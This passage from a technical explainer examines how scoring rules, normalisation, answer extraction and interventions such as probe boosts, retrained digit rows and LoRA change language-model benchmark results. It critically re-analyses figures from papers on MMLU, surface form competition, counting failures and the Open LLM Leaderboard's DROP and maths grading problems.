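No single normalisation is best on every test. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, specifies dividing by characters for HellaSwag, PIQA, MMLU and two others, and the subtraction for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. It specifies no correction for BoolQ, on the grounds that a model should be able to produce words as common as "yes" and "no" without one. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, found that dividing by characters often beat dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA. For models fine-tuned to output the answer's label, dividing by tokens often did better. The tester should choose the normalisation before seeing the results, since picking the best of several afterwards inflates the score.

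### Three versions of MMLU

Differences between these rules once gave Meta's LLaMA models far lower MMLU scores on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that were all presented as running MMLU, each with five solved questions in the prompt.

The original MMLU program, from the Berkeley team that created the benchmark, compared only the scores of the letters A to D. HELM, Stanford's evaluation program, compared scores across the full vocabulary, so it gave no point if the top token was a word such as "Zygote". The January 2023 version of the Harness scored each option's whole line, the letter followed by the answer text.

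| Model | HELM (full vocabulary) | Original (letters only) | Harness (whole answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.351 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.333 |

HELM and the original program give nearly the same scores, probably because five solved questions in the prompt make a letter the obvious next token. HELM's score is higher for five of the eight models that Hugging Face tested. That would be impossible if the prompts and accepted tokens were identical, but the prompts differed slightly. For example, HELM put "Question:" before each question, and the original program did not.

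LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower on the Harness than on the other two. The Harness's rule plausibly explains the gap, since the answer text can affect the total more than the letter does. Suppose the letter B leads A by 0.5 in log-probability, but B's text is ten tokens longer and each extra token lowers B's total by 0.1. B then loses by 0.5. The Harness's prompt also lacked the line naming the subject, and Hugging Face did not test the rule separately from the prompt, so the rule may not account for the whole gap. The Harness's contributors later rewrote its MMLU test to resemble the original, and Hugging Face reports that the new version matches the original's scores.

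The rule also changed which model came first, with Falcon-40B leading under the Harness and LLaMA-65B under the other two. GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to 25% when only letters counted but 33.3% on whole answers, which suggests that its probabilities somewhat favored the text of the correct answer but not the matching letter.

*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, by Mai and Liang, explains that HELM later graded the letter a model generates. Many providers, including Anthropic for Claude 3, did not return token probabilities. Mai and Liang gave nearly every model the same prompts and compared the results with the developers' own figures. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than reported. Of the 17 open-weight models, 16 scored within two points of the reported figures. Mai and Liang had to change the prompt for Claude 3, which replied in full sentences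 until told to answer with a single letter.

### When several wordings share the probability

A correct answer can also lose probability to other ways of saying the same thing. "Bathtub" answers the question about submerging oneself as well as "whirlpool bath" does, and is much more common. If only "whirlpool bath" is among the options, the probability on "bathtub" doesn't count toward it, and "puddle" may score higher. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface form competition. In one of their examples, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. Both are sensible reasons, but the first is about 55 times as probable.

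Their correction is the subtraction described above, with one refinement. They don't delete the whole prompt when measuring the answer's prior probability, but keep a short ending such as "because", so the model still expects the right kind of text:

corrected score(a) = log P(a | full prompt) − log P(a | short ending)

The table gives results for the largest GPT-3 model. The "short ending only" column shows how often the option with the highest prior probability was correct.

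| Test | Chance | Short ending only | Plain sum | Per token | Prior subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

On OpenBookQA, the most probable option without the question was right only about one time in ten, so subtracting this prior preference helped a great deal. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues, the prior was informative. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of the wrong endings were odd in their own right, and subtracting the prior discards that evidence. Scoring the options without the question takes little compute and gives a rough idea of whether subtracting the prior will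 help, though on COPA the correction helped even with a prior slightly above chance.

To test whether competing wordings had caused the low scores, Holtzman et al. (2021) reversed the COPA items so that the model scored the same sentence after each option. No option could then gain or lose through its own wording. They conclude that competition was the main cause, but their GPT-3 results give this little support. Across the four model sizes, reversing the items changed plain-sum accuracy by 0.0, +1.0, −0.2 and −1.6 points, while subtracting the prior on the original items had raised it by 1.2 to 6.0 points. The reversed sentences may have been less natural, which could have cancelled some of the benefit.

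### More probability on the options, but not more right answers

If other wordings take probability from the listed answers, a prompt that moves probability onto the list might be expected to raise accuracy. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested this on six models. They first worked out when competition could matter at all. It cannot change the prediction if

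1 − total(A) < P(top answer) − P(second answer)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" would still rank first even if all of it went to synonyms of "puddle". In the cat example, about 95% of the probability lies outside the digits, and the gap between "5" and "4" is under one percentage point. The remainder is far larger than the gap, so a small amount of probability on "four" could reverse the order.

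Showing the model a list of lettered options and one solved example brought the total probability of the answer choices close to 100% for all six models, but a higher total did not reliably come with higher accuracy. Across prompts on MMLU, the correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both of which had extra training beyond next-token prediction. It was −0.84 for two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie.

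Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured the effects of the options and the question separately. The average total on MMLU was 0% with neither in the prompt and 67% with only the options. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12. The list mostly shows the model what an answer looks like, and the question helps it choose between the answers.

For base models, they recommended leaving the options out of the prompt and correcting for the prior. For instruction-tuned models, they recommended lettered options and no correction. This advice fits more recent base models less well. Qian and colleagues compared pairs of evaluation setups that differed in one choice, checking whether scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. Lettered options did better in 20% of these comparisons for models of two billion parameters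 and 38% for three models of seven to nine billion. Subtracting the prior gave scores more clearly above chance in 66% of comparisons for the small models and 17% for the larger ones.

The choice of setup can affect which training data a developer uses. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, under two setups. One scored full answer texts and measured accuracy, while the other scored answer letters and measured the probability of the correct one. The setups also differed in how they normalised, rescaled and averaged the scores. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.6, so they ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently.

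### When one candidate wins every time

A restricted rule can fail so badly that it returns the same answer to nearly every question. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems whose answers were evenly split among "true", "false" and "unknown". They scored each answer as a whole string, consisting of the label and a closing tag. On one set of 1,000 problems, Qwen3.5-9B's top answer was "unknown" 999 times, giving 33.3% accuracy. Averaging the scores over tokens instead of summing them produced the same collapse, so answer length was not the cause.

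Their repair adds a fixed offset to each label's score, which extends the shifted YES-NO threshold to three answers. They choose the offsets on separate, unlabelled problems so that each label wins about a third of the time. In one problem whose answer is "true", the calculation was:

| Answer | Raw score | Offset | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | −3.49 | 0.00 | −3.49 |
| "true" | −5.89 | +3.25 | −2.64 |
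| "false" | −6.18 | +1.55 | −4.63 |

The offsets raised the 9B model's accuracy to 60.2%, and offsets fitted on only 25 problems gave 58.0% on average. Correct label counts alone would not produce this gain, because with balanced labels, shuffling the corrected answers among the problems should bring accuracy back to about a third. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, Yan and colleagues kept only the problems that a simple word-counting classifier got wrong. The 9B model's corrected answers still beat shuffled ones by 30.5 points.

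Yan and colleagues take the recovery as proof that the model's reasoning was intact behind a faulty readout. Their own comparison of scoring rules points to a less dramatic explanation for much of the gain:

| Model | Label logits at the answer position | Whole string | Whole string with offsets | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 38.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 56.1% | 33.3% | 57.0% | 77.4% |
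| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.4% | 33.3% | 60.2% | 83.0% |

For the two larger models, comparing the label logits without offsets works almost as well as using the corrected string scores. Scoring only the first token of each label gave 56.8% for the 9B model, so the collapse came from the later tokens. For example, a closing tag that is more probable after "unknown" than after "true" would favour "unknown" on every problem. Testers should therefore check whether a simpler rule avoids the collapse before fitting a correction.

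Setting the offsets also requires knowing how common each answer is. If "unknown" were the correct answer to 80% of the problems, forcing it down to a third of the predictions would create errors. The offsets don't help every model. Pythia-12B fell from 34.3% to 33.5% on ProofWriter, and Qwen3.5-9B gained nothing on a test where it already scored 63.8%.

### Counting the items that change

Two rules can have similar accuracies and still disagree on most questions. Zeng and colleagues compared scoring "yes" against "no" with a version that lists "A. yes" and "B. no" in the prompt and scores the letters. They also reversed the letters. On the 500 POPE questions, the results were:

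| Model | "yes" or "no" | A = yes, B = no | Change in points (95% interval) | A = no, B = yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8% | 51.6% | −20.2 (−27.6 to −13.2) | 44.6% |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4% | 66.0% | −16.4 (−20.8 to −11.8) | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2% | 87.0% | +1.8 (−0.4 to +4.0) | 86.0% |

The prompts varied while the images and questions stayed the same, so these differences combine the effects of the letters and the prompts. The smaller models seem to have had trouble with the letters. In an earlier run, reversing them changed SmolVLM-256M's answer on 401 of 500 questions. A model that always chose A, whatever the image, would change its answer on all 500. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its answer on only 7 of 487.

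Accuracy alone cannot show how many answers changed, because gains and losses cancel. If the second rule gains some items that the first got wrong and loses others that it got right, then for N items:

net change = (gained − lost) / N

share changed = (gained + lost) / N

Zeng and colleagues report results for SmolVLM-500M on 104 yes-or-no questions about charts. When the answer options changed from "yes" and "no" to letters, the model gained 40 items and lost 39. Its accuracy rose by only (40 − 39) / 104, or 1.0 point, although (40 + 39) / 104, or 76.0%, of the items changed. Their accuracy table gives 52.9% and 54.8% for the same comparison, a rise of 1.9 points, or two items. An odd number of changes, such as 79, cannot produce a net gain of two, so at least one of the figures must be slightly wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancel in either case.

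With accuracies this close to 50%, two unrelated sets of guesses would differ in correctness on about half the items. A difference on 76% of items suggests that the two versions pushed the model towards opposite answers, for example mostly "yes" under one and mostly "no" under the other. If so, neither accuracy is good evidence that the model read the charts.

The counts also give a quick estimate of the uncertainty. When gains and losses are nearly equal, the standard error of the net change is about √(gained + lost) / N. Here that is √79 / 104, or 8.5 points, so the 95% range extends about 17 points either side of the estimate. Zeng and colleagues repeatedly resampled the images and got an interval of −15.2 to +17.5.

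### Which rule for which purpose

Full-vocabulary scoring shows what a program will receive if it reads one greedy token, and the record should include which token won. Restricted scoring is better for questions about knowledge with short, fixed answers, and should be reported with the total probability of the answer set and the score of the best constant answer. If capital letters or leading spaces vary, the score for an answer should be the summed probability of its accepted spellings, listed in advance.

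Whole-answer scoring works well when the options are phrases, or when a base model is too weak to map its choice to a letter. It requires choosing a normalisation method in advance and also scoring the answers without the question.

When one label scores highest on almost every item, a tester who knows the true mix of labels can fit offsets to the label scores to check whether they still separate the items. These offsets are only for diagnosis, and the model's score under the original rule is still its uncorrected accuracy. If a chat model explains or reasons before it answers, the tester has to grade the written reply instead.

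## Changing the weights so that the answer token wins

A different scoring rule changes the grade but not the output, so a program that reads the model's next token still receives a newline. Putting the correct token first requires changing the logits or the weights that produce them. Garcia tried this on Qwen3-8B with interventions of increasing size. The table gives the accuracy of each intervention on entity counting.

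| Intervention | Numbers trained | Restricted | Full vocabulary | Greedy generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7% | 0% | 7.2% |
| Probe's estimate added to the digit logits | 4,097 | 13.2% | – | 72.4% |
| Probe's estimate forced to win | 4,097 | 98.7% | – | – |
| Digit rows retrained to rank the digits | 36,864 | 60.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Digit rows retrained to beat non-digits too | 36,864 | – | 60.3% | – |
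| LoRA on attention weights | 7.67 million | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The figures come from several runs with different prompts, and the unmodified model's greedy score varies widely with the protocol.

### Adding a probe's estimate to the logits

The smallest intervention leaves the model's weights as they are. A linear probe reads the state at layer 2 and predicts a count, ĉ. The software then adds a boost to the logit of each digit k from 1 to 9:

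boost(k) = α · exp(−(ĉ − k)² / (2σ²))

Here α is the strength of the boost and σ is its width. With an estimate of 4.2, a strength of 10 and a width of 0.5, "4" gains 10 × exp(−0.08) = 9.2, "5" gains 10 × exp(−1.28) = 2.8, and "3" gains 0.6. In the cat example, the boost raises "4" from 14.8 to 24.0, above the newline at 18.2. If the newline had led "4" by 12 before the boost, it would still win by 2.8.

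Garcia also applied the boost at every step of greedy generation, on 900 prompts. Accuracy was 4.4% with a strength of 10 and 72.4% with a strength of 20. The probe's estimates are close to the true count, so the correct digit gains slightly less than the boost's strength. This suggests that the top non-digit led by roughly 9 to 19 logits on most of these prompts. The ranks of the correct digit suggested a smaller lead of 3 to 8 logits, though the prompts may have differed. Only 3.2% of the remaining errors were wrong digits, and in most of the others the model wrote something else before the digit. The preprint's summary table attributes the 72.4% to the forced version of the method, but its detailed results show it came from the boost with a strength of 20.

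The forced version rounds the probe's estimate ĉ to the nearest whole number and adds 100 to that digit's logit. It scored 98.7%, exactly the accuracy of the rounded estimate, because adding 100 makes that digit win regardless of what the model computed. A short script that counted the word "cat" and added 100 to the matching digit's logit would do at least as well without showing anything about the model's own ability to answer.

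Another of Garcia's tasks shows the same dependence on the probe. Qwen3-8B had to name the largest number in a passage and always answered "1", which was right 11.1% of the time. The probe was right on 40.0% of the 90 test prompts, and adding its estimate to the logits raised the model's accuracy to the same level.

The injected answer is also only as accurate as the probe. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. The probe's average prediction levelled off at about 9.9, and it got none of the longer lists right. Forcing its predictions into the output would have given a wrong count every time.

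### A low score with the wrong explanation

In the main comparison, the boost scored 13.2%, about the same as no intervention. Garcia attributes this to the non-digit tokens that already led on all 600 prompts. But the preprint lists the 13.2% under restricted scoring, where only another digit can beat the boosted one.

In the example above, the boost raises "4" by 6.4 logits more than "5", so "5" wins only if it was ahead by more than that before the boost. Such leads seem rare. An earlier run, probably also restricted to digits, reached 93.3% accuracy with a strength of only 5. The preprint also suggests that the probe did not suit the new prompts, but the forced version used a probe on the same task and scored 98.7%.

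The 13.2% was most likely mislabelled and comes from full-vocabulary scoring. The 4.4% in greedy generation at a strength of 10 is consistent with this, since non-digit tokens can win there too.

### Retraining the nine digit rows

The next intervention trains the output-head rows for the digits 1 to 9 on counting prompts with known answers and freezes everything else. Restricted accuracy rose on all four of Garcia's tasks:

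| Task | Original rows | Retrained rows |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| List length | 57.7% | 99.2% |
| Character counting | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Entity counting | 13.7% | 60.7% |

The layers before the output head are unchanged, so the retrained rows are in effect a probe on the final state. As with other probes, their accuracy may come from passage length or other features that correlate with the correct answer.

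Nine rows can even reproduce the rounding of a linear probe. Suppose they give digit k the logit:

logit(k) = k · ĉ − k²/2

This is largest for the whole number nearest to ĉ. With ĉ = 4.2, "3" gets 8.1, "4" gets 8.8 and "5" gets 8.5. (The k²/2 term doesn't depend on the prompt, so the rows would have to get it from a part of the state that hardly varies.)

The retrained rows reached only 60.7%, compared with 98.7% for the probe, which reads an early layer while the rows read the last one. Some of the gap may come from the count being harder to read by the end of the network. Garcia gives an R² of 0.974 for a probe on the final layer before any adaptation. If the counts are evenly spread from 1 to 9, that R² implies a typical error of about 0.42, and rounding would be right about 77% of the time. This explanation is only a possibility, because the preprint reports higher values for that layer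 elsewhere.

Garcia instead attributes the ceiling of about 60% to competition from non-digits, but that competition again cannot affect restricted accuracy. The results for individual counts don't fit that explanation either. Accuracy was 92.3% for a count of 1, fell to 30.6% for 7 and rose to 71.9% for 9, although "9" had the worst rank in the full vocabulary. Confusion between neighbouring digits fits the results better, because 1 and 9 each have only one neighbour in the answer set.

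### When the new rows also have to beat a newline

Subtracting 20 from the logits of all nine digits would leave restricted accuracy unchanged but would stop any digit from winning in the full vocabulary. Rows trained only to rank the digits can drift this way.

Something like this seems to have happened in Garcia's run of 2,000 entity-counting prompts. The retrained rows scored 63.5% under restricted scoring and 0% on the full vocabulary. Greedy generation also scored 0%, because no digit appeared within eight tokens on any prompt, whereas the original rows had produced one in that span on 99.7% of prompts. The retraining itself probably lowered the digit logits, since the original rows produced digits from the same prompts. Garcia instead attributes the failure to the states the model passes through as it writes, where the new rows do not force an early digit.

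A different training target, which required the correct digit to beat the best non-digit by 2 logits, corrected part of this and raised full-vocabulary accuracy on entity counting to 60.3%. With a variant of this training, list length reached 92.7% and character counting 57.7%. Addition fell from 88.7% to 56.0%, so raising the digits' logits can damage a task that already worked.

The preprint's summary table puts the 60.3% and the 0% for greedy generation in one row, but they almost certainly came from different weights. The first token of greedy generation is the highest-scoring token in the full vocabulary, so weights that score 60.3% would also produce the correct digit first on 60.3% of the same prompts. Garcia gives no generation result for the weights trained to beat non-digits.

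Getting the first token right may also not be enough when the answer is longer than one token. Ruscio and Thompson applied their push towards the correct token only at the first step of generation. The correct first token then appeared in 82.7% to 92.5% of the previously failed cases, but the full answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0%. The push cannot be used as a repair because it requires knowing the answer.

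They also had to block tokens without letters or digits at that step, which could have helped by itself. On five Qwen3 models, blocking alone gave a correct full answer in 1.5% to 5.0% of failures, compared with 20.7% to 37.1% when they added the push. The same control would be useful for any method that suppresses formatting tokens and raises the answer's score.

### Adapting the attention layers

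LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is:

W′ = W + B · A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers. Many implementations also multiply B · A by a fixed constant.

Garcia adapted the query and value matrices in all 36 attention layers over 200 training steps. Queries help determine how strongly each position draws on earlier positions, and values determine what information it receives from them. Unlike new digit rows, these changes alter the states, including those at every later step of a reply.

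On entity counting, accuracy was 96.0% under restricted scoring and 91.7% on the full vocabulary. The drop from 91.7% to the table's 83.1% for greedy generation doesn't measure what the model loses by writing freely, because the 83.1% comes from prompts that mixed entity counting, character counting and addition. It is an average over five seeds, which ranged from 71.5% to 89.0%. On entity counting alone, three seeds scored between 94.5% and 97.0%. In the mixed run, full-vocabulary and greedy accuracy were equal for every seed, as one would expect if the model had learned to write the digit first.

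### Does a better rank explain the accuracy?

Garcia argues that LoRA works by redirecting the count so that the output head can read it. The main evidence is the fall in the correct digit's median logit-lens rank from 55,980 to 1. The preprint calls this improvement causal for generation accuracy. Its comparison of adapted components, with one seed for each, points the other way:

| Adapted component | Greedy accuracy | Rank of the correct digit |
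|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 96.0% | 3,384 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| Values | 68.0% | 229 |
| Queries | 67.0% | 14 |
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Keys | 49.5% | 1 |

Adapting the feed-forward layers gave the best accuracy and the worst rank, while adapting the keys, which attention matches against the queries, gave the worst accuracy and the best rank. Across all six runs, higher accuracy almost always went with a worse rank. Six runs are too few to show that a good rank reduces accuracy, but they are enough to contradict the causal claim.

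The comparison between tasks also contradicts it. Garcia writes that tasks whose rank fell to between 1 and 16 reached at least 86.5% in generation, but character counting reached rank 16 and scored 51.2%.

A model can score 96% with a poor first-token rank if it writes a newline and then the right digit. The rank could also be wrong, since the same measurement gave impossible values for addition. The feed-forward layers have the better accuracy in the table, but Garcia interprets this result as a general gain in capacity and still recommends queries and values as the fix for routing.

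Adapting queries and values scored only 63.5% here, compared with at least 94.5% in the main entity-counting runs, possibly because this comparison adapted far less of the model. The preprint lists 0.13 million trained parameters for the queries, which is enough for rank 16 in only one layer. Adapting all 36 layers would take 4.7 million. The listed figure could also be a count per layer, in which case it wouldn't explain the lower score.

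### Teaching the task or exposing an answer

LoRA trains the model on hundreds of counting prompts with their answers, which changes the computation in every layer. The model could learn to output a count it already represents internally, or to count better on these templates. High accuracy after training is compatible with both.

Garcia argues that the count already existed, partly on the grounds that the probe direction at layer 2 stayed the same. The evidence for this is the direction's average absolute cosine with the digit rows, which was 0.0089 before training and 0.0070 after. The direction was therefore nearly at right angles to the digit rows both times, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions it could have turned a long way and remained so. A direct test would compare the old probe direction with the new one, or run the old probe on the adapted model.

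The feed-forward result offers some support for the idea that the model already had the count. Adapting these layers cannot directly change which tokens the answer position attends to, but it can change the information stored at earlier positions, which attention then collects. Venkatesh's work suggests that the adaptation may instead cancel a wrong number written by a late feed-forward block, but Garcia did not test this.

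Testing on new material would help to separate these explanations, because retraining the rows can raise accuracy on one style of prompt and lower it on another. Rows trained on natural-language prompts about five kinds of object scored 65.2% on three other kinds, 52.9 points above the unmodified model, but only 18.0% on the synthetic prompts, slightly below the 20.7% of the original rows. Rows trained on synthetic prompts lowered accuracy in the chat format from 91% to 45.6%.

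Even new words can lower accuracy substantially. Yan and colleagues' probe for Qwen3.5-2B fell from 91.8% accuracy on logic problems with familiar vocabulary to 66.1% on those with new vocabulary.

### What the controls rule out

Shuffling the retrained rows among the digits should reduce accuracy to chance, 11.1%. Garcia compares this with 97.5% for the correct arrangement, measured on the training prompts of an earlier run. In a chat-format test, the correct rows scored 25.7%, the shuffled rows 14.0%, and the original model 17.0%. This confirms that each row has to belong to the right digit. But any working classifier would fail with its labels swapped, so the control can't show whether the model held the count before training.

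Another control retrained the nine digit rows and 50 others, and scored the same 67.5% as retraining the digit rows alone by the same method. Garcia concludes that more rows would not raise the ceiling. But the test used restricted scoring, which does not compare the other 50 rows, so changing them could affect the result only by influencing how the digit rows trained. The control would be informative under full-vocabulary scoring.

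The preprint also predicts that retraining nine rows should outperform retraining the entire output head, a result that would distinguish its explanation from others. The prediction failed in the run that compared them. Retraining nine rows scored 93.8% on held-out prompts, while retraining the whole head, with about 622 million weights, scored 94.2%. The nine rows came close with far fewer retrained weights.

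On MMLU, retraining the output rows lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%. Garcia takes this to confirm that MMLU has no readout problem, because a probe for the answer already aligned well with the rows for A to D. The lack of a gain is consistent with that, but a 14.6-point loss after training on 3,000 MMLU questions also suggests that the training method overfits or has a poor target.

GSM8K is a better control because probes could not recover the answers to its word problems. On problems with single-digit answers, retraining the rows raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 12.8%. Row retraining evidently depends on information already in the final state. However, each run had only 150 training problems, compared with several hundred prompts for counting, which may account for some of the difference.

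Neither test shows whether a counting repair damages other abilities. New digit rows cannot change which of A, B, C and D scores highest, but LoRA can, because it changes the states. Garcia does not report the MMLU accuracy of the model with the counting LoRA.

### The results on Qwen3-14B

Garcia repeated the row retraining and the probe boost on Qwen3-14B, using synthetic counting prompts and restricted scoring:

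| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| Probe boost | 10.8% |
| Retrained digit rows | 58.2% |
| Both | 54.8% |

The retrained rows gained about as much as on the smaller model, which is evidence that the result is not peculiar to Qwen3-8B. The boost's failure is harder to explain. In another run, Garcia tried the boost from ten layers with strengths up to 200, and the best accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 24.5% without it, even though the probes in the deeper layers had an R² of 1.0.

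If an estimate is off by 0.2, a strength of 200 adds about 185 to the correct digit's logit. On the 8B model, adding 100 was enough to make a digit win every time. Garcia attributes the failure to the count direction being even less aligned with the digit rows in the larger model. But the boost is added directly to the logits, so poor alignment with those rows cannot weaken it. Either the probe's estimates were wrong on the test prompts, or the boost did not reach the logits as intended.

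The preprint also reports 90.3% for Qwen3-14B on natural-language prompts. That result combines retrained rows with the forced version of the injection, which adds 100 to the logit of the probe's digit. The injection would outweigh any effect of the rows, so the 90.3% mainly measures the probe's accuracy.

### Evidence for a repair

A repair should be judged by both the answers it fixes and the answers it breaks. Ait Hou and colleagues studied models that often give a nearby even number when a list has an odd number of items. They multiplied the output of one late feed-forward block by −0.5, which is equivalent to changing the block's last weight matrix. On Qwen 2.5 32B, this fixed 84 answers and broke 182. In a related test, smaller changes to the multiplier raised accuracy on even-length lists from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd-length lists from 65.3% to 58.1%, so testing only one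 kind of list would have missed either the gain or the loss.

The same error in two models may also need different repairs. Multiplying by −0.5 fixed about 20% of the odd-length failures in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version, on items Ait Hou and colleagues had not used to choose the layer. On Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same odd-to-even mistake, it fixed 5.5%.

Changing the prompt requires no training, so a change to the weights should have to outperform it. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked models to list the items one by one before giving the total, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B all scored between 97% and 100%. Venkatesh found that separating ten repeated words with commas, newlines or vertical bars changed Llama-3.2-3B's answer from 14 to the correct 10. Qwen3-8B itself reached about 91% on counting prompts when it could write a full reply in its chat format. The LoRA's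 83.1% came from different prompts, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but a user who can wait for a longer reply may not need the LoRA.

To attribute an intervention's effect to a particular mechanism, researchers need to compare the trained model with one that had the same training without the part that targets that mechanism. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematical reasoning by rewarding correct solutions, then repeated the training with an extra term that made the final states just before the answer more alike across correct solutions to a problem. The extra term raised average accuracy by 3.8 to 6.2 points, depending on model size, over the same training without it. If they had compared only with the original models, they would have attributed the whole gain to the term, about 21 points for the 4B model.

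For the counting LoRA, a comparable control would train on the same prompts with random digits as the answers. That model could learn to write a digit first but nothing about the count. Its full-vocabulary accuracy would show how much of the 91.7% comes from the format alone, and restricted scoring would show whether the training disturbed the ranking of the digits.

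## Grading answers the model writes out

When a model can write several tokens, a reply that starts with a newline can still be marked correct, because the answer can come after the newline. The grade then depends on where the reply stops and how the grader finds the answer in it.

Suppose the model's full reply about the four cats is a line break followed by "Let's count: 3 by the pond, then 1 more. Answer: 4". Different protocols would grade it as follows:

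| Protocol | What the grader compares with "4" | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, last number in the reply | "4" | right |
| No limit, first number in the reply | "3" | wrong |
| No limit, exact match | the whole reply | wrong |
| Limit of five tokens | "Let's count:" | wrong |
| Stop at a newline | an empty reply | wrong |

### Stop strings and length limits

A stop string is text that ends generation when the model writes it. Base models usually need one because they tend to keep writing after the answer, for example by inventing another question. A newline is a natural choice if the answers fit on one line. But if the model's first token is a newline, generation ends immediately. The software usually removes the stop string, so the grader receives an empty reply and marks it wrong. The tester can avoid this by putting the newline in the prompt, or by ignoring stop strings until the reply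 contains visible text.

A length limit can cut off a reply before the answer or in the middle of it. Qwen3-8B writes 12 as two tokens, so a limit that falls between them leaves "1". The grader then records a wrong count, although the model was writing the right one.

### How "10" failed to match 10

DROP is a benchmark in which models answer questions about a paragraph by counting, sorting or doing arithmetic. When Hugging Face added it to its public leaderboard, most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post on what went wrong, traces one of the failures step by step. The correct answer was 10. The model wrote "10", two line breaks, and then the start of an invented passage about a 2011 census. The grader processed this reply as follows:

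1. It split the text at separators such as spaces and hyphens. Only line breaks stood between "10" and "Passage:", so the two stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, which deleted the colon.
3. It rewrote every piece that was a number in decimal form. The correct answer became "10.0", but "10" with "Passage" attached was not a number and stayed as it was.
4. It tidied the remaining whitespace, which finally separated "10" from "passage".
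5. It compared the words in the reply with the words in the answer. "10" and "10.0" are different strings, so nothing matched.

Recognising the number would not have been enough. DROP's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the reply's words that are in the answer) with recall (the share of the answer's words that are in the reply). Hugging Face lists seven words for this reply, so even with a match the score would have been low:

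F1 = 2 × (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25

The extra words appeared because the stop string was a full stop. A model that imitated the layout of the solved examples would write its answer, start another passage, and continue to the end of that passage's first sentence. Good models could therefore score worse than weak ones. The stop string also cut 12.25 to 12, and none of the models examined got a decimal answer right.

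Hugging Face tried cutting the saved replies at the first newline instead. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, but this could not restore the missing decimals. In 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the reply had started correctly before it was cut off at the full stop. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. Since the faulty program had followed the benchmark's official code closely, it removed DROP from the leaderboard until there was a new version of the grading. A newline stop would have suited these replies, which began with the answer, but it would return nothing for a reply that begins with a newline.

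### Finding the answer in the reply

The leaderboard had a similar problem with a set of 1,324 hard mathematics questions. Its grader required each solution to end with a fixed sentence containing the answer. When a model put the answer 5 in a LaTeX box, a common way to mark a final result, the grader extracted no answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that a more flexible parser raised the scores of all 3,751 submitted models by an average of 4.66 points, or about 61 questions per model. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models, which typically box their answers, almost tripled.

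A clear extraction rule specifies what to look for, in what order, and what happens if the search fails. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, asked 14 chat models for a letter followed by a full stop. They searched each reply for that pattern first, then for a letter alone or the text of an option, and marked the reply wrong if they found none of these. The order could matter, because a search that looked first for any capital A might match the one in "Answer: C." But they found that such details made little difference. Most of the models nearly always used the requested format, and only weaker ones such as Falcon 7B had trouble.

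Simple rules do worse when replies are less uniform. In *My Answer is C*, string matching identified the chosen option in 55% of replies to survey questions, while a classifier trained on about a thousand labelled replies identified it in 99%.

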